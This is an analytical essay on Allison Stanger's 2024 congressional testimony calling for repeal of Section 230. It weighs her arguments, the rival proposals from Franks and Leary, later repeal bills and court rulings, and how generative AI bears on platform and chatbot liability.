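# Allison Stanger's 2024 testimony to Congress on Section 230 and artificial intelligence

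## Section 230, the April 2024 hearing and what Congress did next

Congress enacted Section 230 (47 U.S.C. 230) in 1996 as part of the Communications Decency Act. It limits the liability of online services for content that other people supply. On 11 April 2024 the political scientist Allison Stanger told a subcommittee of the House Energy and Commerce Committee that Congress should delete the 26 words at the centre of the law. She argued that generative AI (systems that produce new text, images, sound or video on request) now justified repealing Section 230, not just reforming it. The effect of deleting those words depends on the rule they replaced, which courts had developed for newspapers and bookshops.

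### Publishers, distributors and two early lawsuits

At common law a publisher, such as a newspaper, is liable for a defamatory statement as if it had made the statement itself. A distributor, such as a bookshop, a library or a telegraph operator, is liable only if it knew that the material was defamatory or had reason to know. Franks (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dr. Mary Anne Franks*, sets out the distinction at length, because her reading of Section 230 depends on it. (Mary Anne Franks, a law professor at George Washington University, sat on the same panel as Stanger in 2024. The cover of her testimony carries the wrong year.)

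In the 1990s judges had to decide whether an online service was a publisher or a distributor. In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991) a federal court in New York treated CompuServe, which sold access to a library of news publications, as a distributor. CompuServe had not screened the material and did not know about the defamation, so it was not liable. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995) a New York state judge held Prodigy liable as a publisher after an anonymous user of its financial bulletin board accused the brokerage Stratton Oakmont of fraud. Prodigy tried to keep offensive posts off its boards, and the judge treated that screening as editorial control. Leary (2024) notes in *Prepared Written Testimony* that the brokerage's leaders later pleaded guilty to manipulating stocks during the same period.

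Together the two rulings penalised content moderation, meaning a platform's decisions to remove, restrict, label or leave up what users post. A service that moderated its boards risked a publisher's liability for whatever it missed, while one that never looked was safe. Two members of the House, the Republican Chris Cox and the Democrat Ron Wyden, wrote what became Section 230 to remove that penalty. The Senate had passed its own bill against indecent material online, and the negotiators who reconciled the two chambers' texts kept both. The Supreme Court struck down much of the Communications Decency Act in 1997, but Section 230 survived.

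### What the section does

The section runs to about a thousand words, by Franks's count in Miller's *Transcript* (2024) of the hearing, and most of them are findings, policy aims, definitions and exceptions. Its two main provisions, (c)(1) and (c)(2), roughly protect a service for what it leaves up and what it takes down, respectively. Under the 26 words of (c)(1), no provider or user of an online service "shall be treated as the publisher or speaker" of information from "another information content provider". Under (c)(2), a service is not liable for removing or restricting, in good faith, material that it considers obscene, harassing, excessively violent "or otherwise objectionable".

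An information content provider is whoever creates or develops content, in whole or in part. Section 230 does not shield such a provider for that content. A newspaper therefore has the protection of (c)(1) for its readers' comments and none for its own articles, and a platform that helps to develop a user's post can lose the shield for it. (The dispute over AI-written text starts from this definition.)

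The section also leaves federal criminal law untouched, so federal prosecutors can charge a platform regardless of (c)(1). In 2018 Congress added an exception for sex trafficking, which lets victims bring certain civil claims and lets states prosecute conduct that federal trafficking law also forbids. Otherwise, states have much less power than the federal government to prosecute platforms. According to Leary, nearly all the state attorneys general have asked Congress three times to let them enforce their own criminal laws against platforms.

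The first federal appeals court to interpret (c)(1) read it broadly, and most others followed. The case, *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), began when someone posted advertisements on AOL for T-shirts that joked about the Oklahoma City bombing and listed Kenneth Zeran's telephone number. Zeran complained to AOL and later sued it for acting too slowly. Under the old rule, AOL looked like a distributor that knew about the problem, which would have made it liable. The Fourth Circuit held that distributor liability is a kind of publisher liability, and that (c)(1) rules out both.

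In their memo for the 2024 hearing, the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Communications and Technology Subcommittee Hearing* (2024), committee staff traced how far this reading had spread. Courts had protected platforms for selecting, editing and recommending posts, and in some cases for the design of the product. One of the staff's two design examples, a ruling in favour of Snap, was out of date because the Ninth Circuit had reversed it in 2021. Some judges had also used (c)(1) to protect decisions to remove posts, without asking about the good faith that (c)(2) requires. Franks adds cases about sex-trafficking advertisements and unlawful gun sales. She also quotes Judge Frank Easterbrook, who pointed out in 2003 that many services can be expected to do nothing, because precautions cost money and a service escapes liability whether or not it takes them.

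*Zeran*'s reading of the statute is debatable. Franks contends that Congress wrote "publisher" and left out "distributor" on purpose, and Justice Clarence Thomas drew the same distinction in 2020, when the Supreme Court declined to hear *Malwarebytes*. But Congress amended the section in 2018, after two decades of rulings that followed *Zeran*, and left (c)(1) unchanged. That doesn't prove Congress agreed with the broad reading, but it makes it harder to call that reading a mistake Congress never had the chance to correct.

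The timing of the defence matters nearly as much as its scope. Platforms raise Section 230 in a motion to dismiss, before discovery, the compulsory exchange of evidence. A plaintiff who loses at that stage never sees the company's internal documents. Leary considers this a second injury, because often only the company has the proof. Defenders of the law value the early timing because it gets meritless cases dismissed before they become expensive.

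The Supreme Court could have settled some of this in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023). Nohemi Gonzalez, a US citizen, was one of the 130 people killed in the 2015 Paris attacks, for which Islamic State claimed responsibility. Her father sued Google, arguing that YouTube's recommender algorithm, the software that chooses and ranks what each user sees, had suggested the group's videos and helped it recruit. The question for the Court was whether (c)(1) covers recommendations. In *Twitter v. Taamneh*, a companion case about a nightclub shooting in Istanbul, the justices held unanimously that the platforms were not liable for failing to keep Islamic State off their services. That decision left the Gonzalez claim with little legal basis, and the Court sent it back without ruling on Section 230.

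### The hearing of 11 April 2024

The Communications and Technology Subcommittee met eleven months later, for nearly three hours. All four members whose opening statements Miller records wanted the law changed, but none asked for repeal.

Bob Latta, the Ohio Republican who chaired the hearing, complained that large platforms silence conservatives while leaving up drug sales and child exploitation, and called for "thoughtful and targeted reforms". Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Republican chair of the full committee, compared the platforms to newspaper editors who decide what makes the front page, and argued that they should answer for those choices. Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat, had helped negotiate the 1996 act. She still believed in protecting users' speech, but thought that a platform becomes more than a conduit once its algorithms pick what each person sees. She argued that courts should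 then be able to examine the harm, and that the platform should be able to defend itself. Frank Pallone, the committee's senior Democrat, put most of the blame on judges. He noted that one telephone company had even invoked Section 230 over fraudulent robocalls, and he thought Congress should not wait for the courts to correct themselves.

The agreement is narrower than it sounds. Complaints that platforms remove too much are mainly about (c)(2) and the platforms' own First Amendment rights, while complaints that they leave too much up are about (c)(1). In *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record*, Stanger (2024) acknowledges this split and says both parties have a point. But deleting (c)(1) does far more to address the second complaint than the first.

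Stanger was then a professor of international politics and economics at Middlebury College in Vermont and a senior fellow at Harvard's Ash Center for Democratic Governance and Innovation. Her next book, *Who Elected Big Tech?*, was under contract with Yale University Press, and she gave 2025 as its publication date. The other two witnesses, Franks and Mary Graw Leary of the Catholic University of America, were law professors. Franks also heads the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, and Leary studies the exploitation of women and children.

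All three witnesses criticized the law as courts apply it. Mike Masnick, who runs the technology site Techdirt and is Stanger's main published critic, objected that nobody on the panel defended it. His objection has some force, because the subcommittee heard three remedies but had no witness whose role was to explain the harm each would do. Franks came closest to dissenting when she warned in her written testimony that some of the most pernicious recent attacks on free speech have come "in the guise of Section 230 reform". She was referring to attempts to make platforms carry speech they would rather remove.

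### Three remedies

Franks proposed the lightest edit. She would leave (c)(2) as it is and change (c)(1) in two ways. First, she would replace "information" with "speech". People shop, pay bills and sell guns online, and the present wording lets a platform claim the defence for all of it. Under Franks's wording, a platform would first have to show that the material at issue was speech. Second, the defence would cover only speech that someone else "wholly" provided, and a service would lose it by intentionally encouraging or soliciting harmful speech, earning revenue from it, or showing deliberate indifference to the harm.

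The revenue condition could make the rest of Franks's amendment largely irrelevant. A platform funded by advertising earns money from nearly everything its users post. If courts read the condition literally, the largest companies would almost never qualify for protection under (c)(1), while sites that carry no advertising would keep it. A narrower reading, limited to money a service makes from content it knows to be harmful, would better fit her emphasis on deliberate indifference.

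Leary would keep (c)(2) and end every other immunity in the section, both against civil suits by victims and against state laws that mirror federal crimes. Platforms would be liable for hosting, amplifying or distributing material that they "know or should know" is illegal or exploitative. This is close to distributor liability, which *Zeran* ruled out, though Leary would extend it well beyond defamation. A platform could defend itself at trial by showing that it had taken reasonable care, but by then the plaintiff would have seen its documents. Leary suggests that a federal agency could define reasonable care.

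Stanger's remedy is the simplest to state, but her wording makes it easy to misread. In her written testimony she refers throughout to repealing Section 230, and she closes by wishing the law a "respectful burial". The change she describes is smaller: "all it takes is deleting twenty-six words". When Rodgers asked about small companies, Stanger spoke more clearly of repealing (c)(1), which would leave (c)(2), the definitions and the exceptions in place.

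Franks quotes the tort scholar Benjamin Zipursky, who reads (c)(2) as barring courts from treating a service's moderation efforts as grounds for liability. If that is right, the *Prodigy* ruling would still have no force if Congress repealed only (c)(1), and a service could keep screening posts without being treated as a publisher for doing so. Repealing the whole section would remove that protection too.

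Deleting 26 words would not deliver everything Stanger asks for, either. She also wants the law to protect platforms from "gotcha" litigation, to provide an orderly way of deciding controversial cases, and to demand reasonable efforts in place of perfection. Somebody would have to draft all that, and the result might look a good deal like Leary's proposal. (In October 2024 Stanger herself moved to a more limited plan, "repeal and renew", with the computer scientist Jaron Lanier and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister.)

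### From reform to repeal bills

The bills that followed went further than any of the three witnesses had. In May 2024, a month after calling for reform, Rodgers and Pallone published a draft that would have ended all of Section 230, including (c)(2), after 31 December 2025. This was a sunset clause, which makes a law lapse on a fixed date unless Congress acts. The subcommittee held a hearing on the draft on 22 May. The timing is not evidence that Stanger's testimony prompted the draft, although she had written that the law should have had a sunset clause from the start. Rodgers had already led a proposal to reform the section in the previous Congress. Congress never passed the draft, and the law remained intact after the proposed end date.

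Two more attempts came in December 2025, a day apart. Harriet Hageman, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the US House of Representatives' *H.R. 6746* (2025), which would end the section after 31 December 2026. She says the deadline is meant to force Congress to reform the law, according to the Office of Congresswoman Harriet Hageman's *Congresswoman Hageman Introduces the Sunset to Reform Section 230 Act* (2025). The US Senate's *Sunset Section 230 Act* (2025) has much broader backing, with five Republican and five Democratic sponsors led by Lindsey Graham of South Carolina and Dick Durbin of Illinois. It would repeal the section two years after enactment so that people harmed online can sue, according to the Office of Senator Dick Durbin's *Durbin, Graham Introduce Bill To Sunset Section 230 Immunity For Tech Companies* (2025). In January, the Florida Republican Jimmy Patronis introduced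 a fourth bill, the US House of Representatives' *Promoting Responsible Online Technology and Ensuring Consumer Trust Act* (2026), which would also repeal the whole section.

None of them got far. Legisletter's tracking page *H.R. 6746* (2026), last updated in April, showed no cosponsors for Hageman's bill and no action since its referral to committee. At the end of August, PolicyRisk's tracking page *Sunset Section 230 Act* still listed the Senate bill only as introduced. Section 230 remained in force in early December 2026, and any bill that has not passed will lapse when this Congress ends in January.

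Even the Senate sponsors seem to have hedged. MLex's *US Sen. Durbin calls to end Section 230* (2026) reports that Durbin pressed for the sunset again in March 2026, after juries in New Mexico and California found social media companies liable under consumer protection law. But when Medill News Service asked Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat and cosponsor, about the bill's chances in committee, he talked instead about the Kids Online Safety Act, which would leave Section 230 in place.

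By November, Durbin and the Missouri Republican Josh Hawley, another cosponsor, hoped to legislate through the annual defence bill. *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026) describes a measure of theirs, included in a package of amendments to the Senate version, that would let more victims of child sexual exploitation sue platforms that intentionally, knowingly or recklessly promoted or facilitated the abuse. The measure falls far short of repeal but is fairly close to what Leary had asked for, though recklessness is harder to prove than her "should know" standard. Durbin retires in January, so the sunset bill will lose one of its two leaders.

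The two senators also introduced a bill against compulsory arbitration in cases of online harm to minors. Hawley complained that the gaming platform Roblox holds child victims to agreements to settle disputes privately. Such agreements would also limit the effect of Stanger's proposal to delete (c)(1), because people bound by them still couldn't take their claims to court.

Pallone had urged Congress not to wait for the courts, but the courts acted first. MLex's *Ninth Circuit says Section 230 can't provide Meta, TikTok immunity* (2026) reports that on 10 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, dismissed appeals by Meta and TikTok because Section 230 is a defence to liability and does not give immunity from suit. Two days later, in Masnick and Beadon's *section 230*, Techdirt's running file on the law, Masnick responded that the court had removed the law's true benefit, which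 was getting bogus cases thrown out at the earliest moment. That is probably too strong, because a platform can still ask for dismissal at the outset. But if the trial judge refuses, the platform can no longer appeal immediately, and so loses the chance to avoid discovery while the appeal runs.

In May 2026 the Supreme Court declined to review a ruling that X is immune from federal claims, and from some product liability claims, over child pornography on the platform, according to Mealey's *High Court Won't Review Ruling Finding X Immune Under CDA* (2026). In August Meta asked the Court to review a decision it had lost in Nevada's highest court, which let the state sue over features such as endless scroll and autoplay. The Nevada court reasoned that (c)(1) protects platforms from claims about the content of posts but not from claims about content-neutral design. Meta's *Petition for a Writ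 of Certiorari* (2026) counts eight federal appeals courts and state courts on Meta's side and four on Nevada's. Meta has an interest in the outcome, but its count suggests that the 26 words Stanger wants to delete already protect platforms less in some states than in others.

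## Would repeal make platforms safer and speech freer?

Stanger had published most of her case two months before the hearing. In February 2024 she and Jaron Lanier wrote an essay for Wired, *The One Internet Hack That Could Save Everything*, and Stanger reused several passages in her testimony. The hack was to delete (c)(1). Between them, the two texts make five claims about liability:

- Section 230 gives platforms a blanket exemption that no other American industry has.
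- The exemption sustains an advertising business that rewards whatever holds people's attention, which is often outrage.
- Without (c)(1), companies would "need only uphold the First Amendment", and courts would supply the rules.
- Smaller and decentralised services would gain ground on the giants.
- The commercial cost would be small, and the decline of Twitter (now X) suggests that investors might even benefit.

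### The shield and the business behind it

The exemption is broad, but "blanket" overstates it. Besides the exceptions for federal crimes and sex trafficking, Congress excluded copyright and other intellectual property claims. The exemption isn't unique either, since a 2005 statute shields gun makers from most lawsuits over crimes committed with their products. Large platforms also aren't the only defendants that use it. Keller (2026), in *Statement of Daphne Keller*, lists newspapers, universities, libraries, bloggers and makers of anti-spam tools among them. (Keller, who spent ten years as a lawyer at Google and another ten studying platform law at Stanford, gave the statement to the Senate Commerce Committee in March 2026.) She also cites a study of cases in which platforms raised Section 230. Courts relied mainly on the law in 42% of the cases, and in another 28% they rejected the plaintiff's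 claim without needing it.

Stanger's comparison with publishers is stronger, because a platform can spread a user's libel much further than most newspapers could and still avoid a lawsuit.

The link to advertising is weaker. In his Techdirt reply to the Wired essay, Masnick points out that CompuServe, Prodigy and AOL, the companies in the early lawsuits, relied mainly on subscriptions, and that the first company to concentrate on algorithmic recommendation was Netflix, which didn't host users' posts. So Section 230 didn't create either the business model or the algorithms. But a more modest version of Stanger's claim still holds: a company that isn't liable for the harm its feed does has less reason to change the feed. Masnick answers that chasing engagement eventually drives away users and advertisers, and that Facebook and YouTube have toned it down for that reason. Neither he nor Stanger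 estimates how much liability would add to that commercial pressure.

### What the First Amendment would do

Masnick's main legal objection, in Techdirt's *Congressional Testimony On Section 230 Was So Wrong*, is that companies cannot "uphold" the First Amendment, because it restrains only government. In her *Daedalus* essay *The First Amendment Meets the Virtual Public Square*, Stanger (2024) herself calls the amendment "mute" on censorship by corporations, so she presumably meant something else by "uphold".

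She may have meant that platforms should leave up all lawful speech. Deleting (c)(1) would impose no such duty, and the Supreme Court has since made it hard for a state to impose one. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (July 2024), the justices considered Florida and Texas laws that limited how large platforms moderate. They sent both cases back for fuller analysis, but the majority explained that a platform engages in its own expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts, and that a state may not override those choices to get the balance of views it prefers. Few people would enjoy the result of such a duty anyway, since a knitting forum, in Masnick's example, could no longer ban politics.

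Stanger may instead have meant that platforms would be liable only for speech the Constitution doesn't protect, such as defamation or incitement. That is right, and Keller agrees, but it weakens the claim that repeal would make platforms safer. Stanger and Lanier hoped that liability would force platforms to prevent mass harassment. Most harassment, hate speech and disinformation is lawful, however, and a victim would lose a suit based only on lawful speech even if (c)(1) were repealed.

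Stanger expects courts to develop First Amendment law for the internet once the liability shield is gone. They have already had chances to recognise new exceptions to First Amendment protection. Masnick cites *United States v. Stevens* (2010), in which the Supreme Court refused to create one even for videos of animal cruelty. Courts could more plausibly develop ordinary tort law, such as the care a platform owes its users, as Leary asked at the hearing. Keller doubts that clear rules would emerge, because torts differ by state and the facts differ by platform. I am less doubtful than she is, because courts did eventually produce workable rules for defective products, though it took them decades.

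In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court struck down a law that punished booksellers for stocking obscene books even if they didn't know the contents. Masnick and Keller infer that platforms without Section 230's immunity would face the moderator's dilemma, in which a platform liable for what it knows about will either stop looking or remove far too much. Keller's evidence comes from copyright, where Section 230 doesn't apply. The video site Vimeo employed people to screen uploads for obscenity and hate speech. It then spent more than a decade in court over whether those people might have noticed infringing videos and left them up.

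Her evidence of excessive removal is more mixed. Businesses have used copyright complaints against competitors, and governments have used them against critical journalists, often successfully. She also reports Google's figures for Europe's "right to be forgotten", under which people ask search engines to drop results about them. The requests covered 7.8 million web pages, and nearly half were legally invalid, which shows that people readily send bad complaints. But Google must have examined the requests to know they were invalid, so a rich company evidently doesn't grant every request, though a poorer one might.

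Deleting (c)(1) alone would weaken platforms' incentive not to screen content if (c)(2) still protected screening, as Zipursky's reading implies. Leary's "should know" standard would also weaken that incentive by making it risky for platforms to ignore what users post. Neither change would reduce the pressure to remove too much, and Leary's standard would probably increase it.

Keller adds that Section 230 helps platforms resist pressure from officials. Threats from Brendan Carr, who chairs the Federal Communications Commission, temporarily drove the comedian Jimmy Kimmel off the air. When CBS declined to broadcast Stephen Colbert's interview with a Senate candidate, viewers could still watch it on YouTube. The comparison is imperfect because broadcasters, unlike websites, depend on federal licences.

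### A false review on Yelp

According to Miller's transcript, Diana Harshbarger, a Tennessee Republican, asked at the hearing whether Yelp becomes a publisher if it examines a complaint about a review and decides whether to keep the review. Leary wasn't sure. She thought such cases would depend on the platform's state of mind, since Yelp can't know whether somebody's dinner was bad. Stanger talked about Reddit, where users vote posts up and down.

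Suppose a Yelp reviewer falsely writes that inspectors closed a restaurant because of rats. If the review only called the food awful, a defamation suit would fail because that is an opinion. The owner sends Yelp a clean inspection report and asks it to remove the review.

Under present law the owner can sue the reviewer, who may be anonymous or have no money. Yelp can leave the review up and get a suit dismissed under (c)(1), even though it has seen the report. If Yelp removes the review, (c)(2) protects it from a suit by the reviewer.

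With (c)(1) deleted, a court would probably treat Yelp as a distributor. Yelp would face little risk before the owner's letter arrived. Afterwards it would have reason to know that the review was false, and could owe damages for leaving it up. This owner would be better off than under current law. But the owner of a restaurant that did have rats could send a similar letter with an older report, and Yelp has no inspectors to check the claim. Yelp would be tempted to remove both reviews, because a lawsuit is expensive and a single review is worth very little to it. Many states have laws that let defendants get suits meant to silence critics dismissed early, which would help Yelp in some places.

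Repealing the whole section would also remove Yelp's protection under (c)(2). The owner could argue, as Stratton Oakmont did against Prodigy, that screening suspicious reviews makes Yelp a publisher, responsible for a review even if the owner never sent a letter about it. The owner would still have to prove some fault, which the Supreme Court has required in defamation cases like this one since 1974. The reviewer could also sue over a removal, though that claim would probably fail under the First Amendment and Yelp's terms of service. Yelp might reasonably decide to screen less, or to stop accepting reviews that allege facts.

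### Who could afford the lawsuits

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who told the hearing he had run a technology company for 30 years, argued against repeal. He thought the early bulletin boards could never have checked everything their users wrote, and nobody would have hosted those posts at the risk of being sued. He asked Leary whether she was really saying the world would be better if people sued each other more, and conceded that this was a little uncharitable. He said lawsuits, including those without merit, make cars more expensive because nobody can build a perfect car.

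Leary accepted the comparison but used it to argue for liability. She said that a carmaker that installs another company's part is liable if it knew or should have known that the part was faulty, and that the law has never given carmakers immunity just because perfection is impossible. Obernolte replied that platforms don't intend the drug sales that happen on them, and Leary answered that courts should examine that question. Her analogy works well for product features and for images of child abuse, which are illegal wherever they appear. It works less well for defamation, because a carmaker can test a part, while a platform often can't find out whether a post is true.

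Stanger was less worried about small companies, which she thought were better placed than the giants to oversee what they host. Masnick's objection is the cost of being sued. Another Techdirt article puts the cost of a dismissal under Section 230 at $50,000 to $100,000, and that of a First Amendment defence at perhaps $5 million to $10 million. Masnick's earlier critique of the testimony put the second figure at hundreds of thousands of dollars. The two estimates differ by a factor of ten or more, but even the lower one could put a small company out of business. Keller reports that an early-stage startup's total spending averages $55,000 a month.

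Her best example is Veoh, a video site that offered much the same service as YouTube and faced very similar copyright claims. Both companies won in court, but YouTube survived more than $100 million in legal fees, while Veoh went bankrupt. Copyright law allows damages of up to $150,000 per work, so it attracts bigger suits than most defamatory posts would, but Veoh still shows that a company can be legally in the right and fail anyway.

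In *Daedalus*, Stanger offers three replies. She suggests that small firms can now use generative AI to help moderate. That would make reviewing posts cheaper, but it wouldn't cover legal fees or establish whether the restaurant had rats. She also argues that users could sue for breach of contract over politically motivated removals. But platforms write the contracts and usually reserve wide discretion to remove posts. Finally, she accepts that there may be many frivolous lawsuits and asks whether that is worse than letting companies knowingly endanger teenagers. It probably isn't, if those are the alternatives, but the lawsuits may ruin companies that didn't endanger anyone.

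Repeal would leave decentralised services especially exposed to lawsuits, because volunteers run many Mastodon servers and a plaintiff could sue those volunteers. A less serious problem is that Stanger's testimony calls Bluesky and Mastodon "decentralized autonomous organizations". Masnick is right that they aren't, because the term describes organisations that people run through token votes or automated contracts, often using cryptocurrency.

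Stanger also told the subcommittee that Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, had endorsed repealing Section 230 the week before. The only support Masnick could find for this was a Digiday report, *Hillary Clinton and Google’s Eric Schmidt both suggest Section 230 reform* (2024). It lists Schmidt among speakers who called for reform, but the remarks it quotes from him are about television's old equal time rule, not Section 230. Even if Schmidt did favour repeal, that would be weak evidence that repeal is harmless. Keller says large companies that accept changes to the law do so because they can live with the consequences and their smaller rivals can't.

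### What happened to Twitter

Stanger cited Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter as commercial evidence for repeal. Under Musk, the company welcomed content that might have exposed it to liability without Section 230, for example by letting the conspiracy theorist Alex Jones return. By early 2024, one investor estimated that the company had lost more than 70% of its value. Stanger inferred that repeal might restore some of that value.

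The valuation has since changed. Musk paid $44 billion in 2022. In March 2025 his AI company, xAI, bought X in a share deal that valued it at $45 billion including debt, or $33 billion without. Musk controlled both companies, so the price is weak evidence of what an outside buyer would have paid. SpaceX, another Musk company, then acquired xAI in February 2026, which makes a separate value for X even harder to establish.

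Twitter's owner and policies changed, but (c)(1) applied to the company throughout, so neither the fall nor the recovery can show what repeal would do. If loose moderation did drive advertisers away, the episode supports Masnick's view that companies have a commercial reason to moderate even with the shield in place.

### Hosting and amplification

Lanier, Stanger and Tang write in *Sunset and Renew* that "merely repealing Section 230 is insufficient". Stanger's October 2024 plan, "repeal and renew", would remove platforms' legal shield for algorithmic amplification but keep the protection for people's direct speech. Companies would be liable for demonstrable harm from feeds they tune for engagement.

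The new plan deals with Wikipedia better than the testimony did. Wikipedia could keep its protection under the plan because it doesn't sell virality as a product. In the testimony, Stanger doubted that defamation suits endangered Wikipedia, because its editors are humans with First Amendment rights and its articles don't go viral. Masnick replied that humans get sued for defamation all the time, and that people do sue over Wikipedia articles.

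Lanier and colleagues call the distinction "readily definable", since companies openly advertise and sell engagement-driven curation. But that makes it easier to classify a business than to classify how it treats a particular post. Yelp would be amplifying the rat review if it emailed it to everyone nearby because alarming reviews get clicks, and only hosting it if it listed reviews by date. It is harder to classify what Yelp would be doing if it put the reviews that readers found most useful at the top. Reddit's voting system, which Stanger praised at the hearing, does something similar. Franks resisted using algorithms as the dividing line, because the same sorting could steer a vulnerable 14-year-old away from material about eating disorders.

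The Argument's *Treat Big Tech like Big Tobacco* proposes a more technical test. A platform would lose protection when it promotes content with recommendation algorithms based on reinforcement learning, a method that learns from the results of its own choices. A court could check that more easily, but a company could switch to another method with the same effect.

*Moody* leaves some room for the plan, because the majority did not decide whether the First Amendment protects a feed that responds only to users' behaviour and applies no content standards of its own. Stanger and her co-authors want to reach feeds close to that kind. But most large feeds also apply content standards, predicting what people will click while demoting some of what the platform's rules disfavour. Keller thinks lawmakers are not allowed to regulate amplification to promote or demote lawful speech.

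In August 2024 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, used *Moody* to reach part of Stanger's goal without a change to the statute. *Anderson v. TikTok* concerned a ten-year-old girl who died after TikTok recommended a video of a "blackout challenge", in which people choke themselves until they faint. The court reasoned that if a platform's curation is its own expression, the recommendation isn't information from "another" provider, and (c)(1) doesn't cover it. The Fourth Circuit reached the opposite result in *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), holding that (c)(1) barred claims that Facebook's algorithm had helped radicalise the gunman in the 2015 Charleston church shooting.

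Under the Third Circuit's reasoning, platforms also have another defence. Masnick argues that a recommendation is an opinion about what a user wants to see, and that a platform sued over one would almost certainly win under the First Amendment. This is too confident, because a newspaper can lose a libel suit over its articles even though they are its own expression. But he may often be right, and in those cases deleting (c)(1) would mainly make it slower and more expensive for the platform to win.

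Plaintiffs have had more success with claims about product design. In *KGM v. Meta*, as Prospect describes it, the plaintiff's lawyers blamed the overall design of the services for her depression and anxiety, and compared it to gambling machines and tobacco. *There's one redesign that could change everything about digital politics* (Schwarz, 2026) reports that a California jury found Meta and Google negligent in March 2026. Outside the Beltway's *Social Media 'Addiction' Verdict* quotes the main objection, that endless scrolling harms nobody without posts to scroll through, so design claims bring back the liability that Congress meant to end in 1996. This objection is persuasive where a platform could avoid liability only by removing certain posts, but less so where it could switch off autoplay and leave every post in place.

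Keller would let the courts finish deciding cases about autoplay, endless scroll and notifications before Congress acts. She sees fewer constitutional problems with limits on data collection or rules that let users choose among competing providers of content moderation. Stanger told the subcommittee that she would like to choose her own algorithm, and Congress could pursue that without deleting (c)(1).

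## Generative AI as a reason for repeal

Stanger could have made most of this case in 2019, but generative AI moved her from reform to repeal. Her testimony makes three arguments about AI without separating them. The first is that AI automates the harms of social media, so reform is no longer enough. The second is that AI companies should not inherit the immunity that Section 230 gives platforms. The third is that platforms reward low-quality content, which spoils the text AI models learn from, so American leadership in AI depends on repeal.

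### Automated harm

Anna Eshoo, who co-chaired the House AI Caucus, asked Stanger at the hearing why generative AI made it critical to change Section 230. Stanger replied that AI "exponentially increased" every harm the hearing had covered, because it automates disinformation and quickly produces new deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video). She told Yvette Clarke, a New York Democrat, much the same about harassment. According to Miller's transcript, Franks said that abusive tools that used to be expensive and hard to operate are now available to anyone.

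The clearest numbers concern child abuse. Leary told the subcommittee that the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children received 36 million reports in 2023. The centre counted about 4,700 that involved generative AI, or roughly 0.01% of the total. That number rose to 67,000 in 2024 and passed a million in 2025, though most of the 2025 reports came from Amazon, which had found the material while screening training data.

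Fast growth is a reason to act, but not obviously a reason to prefer repeal to reform. In *Daedalus*, Stanger supplies the missing step by discussing a commission that Lee Bollinger, then president of Columbia University, and Geoffrey Stone, a law professor at the University of Chicago, had convened on social media and the First Amendment. In 2022 the commission rejected repeal as a cure worse than the disease, because it would favour large platforms. Instead, companies would keep the liability shield if they joined a self-regulatory body under a new federal agency. The two bodies would notify platforms of hateful content and punish those that did not comply. (That condition would face a serious First Amendment challenge, since most hate speech is lawful.)

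Stanger calls the plan reasonable for its time, but the commission reported just before the launch of ChatGPT. She thinks freely available AI models will now produce an "avalanche" that no new agency could oversee.

Courts are not obviously faster. Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI in June 2023 over one answer in which ChatGPT falsely accused him of embezzlement, and a Georgia court took until May 2025 to rule against him. The lawsuits accusing social media companies of addicting children began in 2022. In *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered*, Stanciuc (2026) counts 2,400 of them in August 2026, when the Ninth Circuit let them proceed without deciding whether Section 230 applies. Deleting (c)(1) would remove only the part of the delay that comes from litigating that question.

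A better argument for Stanger would be that liability changes companies' behavior before any verdict. A company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to take precautions without waiting for a regulator to list them, and a duty of reasonable care doesn't need rewriting every time the technology changes. Those are advantages over an agency. But AI also makes the platform's job harder. A platform can't easily tell which of many generated posts are false, and people can use the same models to write complaints against true posts in bulk. Both agencies and plaintiffs would also struggle to reach someone running a downloaded model abroad. Stanger also suggests that assemblies representing all Americans should oversee content moderation, but it is hard to see why those would work faster than an agency.

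Congress has since passed a quicker remedy for one kind of AI abuse, the Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, thirteen months after the hearing. The act criminalizes publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the removal rule, which took effect in May 2026. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who led the bill with the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar, told a Senate hearing in March 2026 that Congress had done this without amending Section 230.

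The act resembles the commission's plan more than Stanger's, and 48 hours is far quicker than a lawsuit. But the same approach would work less well for disinformation, because a false claim about a politician is often harder to recognise than an intimate image.

### Does the shield cover AI output?

Stanger wrote that some investors, whom she did not name, had apparently expected Section 230 to cover "AI-generated transformations of human content", and that they could easily adjust if it didn't. She also connected this to avoiding payment for creative work, but that is a matter of copyright, which Section 230 doesn't cover. Repeal would therefore not decide whether developers must pay the writers and artists whose work they train on, though it could affect their liability when a chatbot defames somebody or gives dangerous advice.

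The other witnesses thought the current text already gave AI companies no immunity in such cases. Franks argued that a system that produces a new image or paragraph is an information content provider, the statute's term for whoever creates or develops content. Leary agreed, as did Ann Kuster, a New Hampshire Democrat who raised the spread of AI-made nude images of girls in schools. But both professors thought courts had misread (c)(1) for almost thirty years and might do so again. Franks wanted Congress to exclude generative AI explicitly. Her written proposal to limit (c)(1) to speech "wholly provided" by someone else would have much the same effect.

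Cox and Wyden, who wrote the law, have also said that it doesn't cover generative AI. The nonpartisan Congressional Research Service's *Section 230 Immunity and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), written before any court had ruled on generative AI products, is less definite. It predicted that the answer would vary with the product and the claim, because many courts ask whether a company materially contributed to what makes the content unlawful.

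Two older cases show how that test works. The Ninth Circuit shielded the website Roommates.com for an open text box where people described the roommate they wanted, but not for search and email systems that the site had designed to limit listings by sex, sexual orientation and the presence of children. Another appeals court shielded Google when a search result wrongly suggested that a man had been involved in a case about indecency with a child. Google's software had removed spaces and changed the font, but those edits did not create the false impression.

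A chatbot that quotes a web page works much like Google's search results, but one that invents a criminal conviction does not, because nobody else supplied the falsehood. Other cases fall in between. In one early lawsuit, the plaintiff alleged that an AI summary on Microsoft's Bing had mixed facts about him with facts about a man with a similar name who had pleaded guilty to seditious conspiracy. Each fact may have come from another website, but the damaging combination was new.

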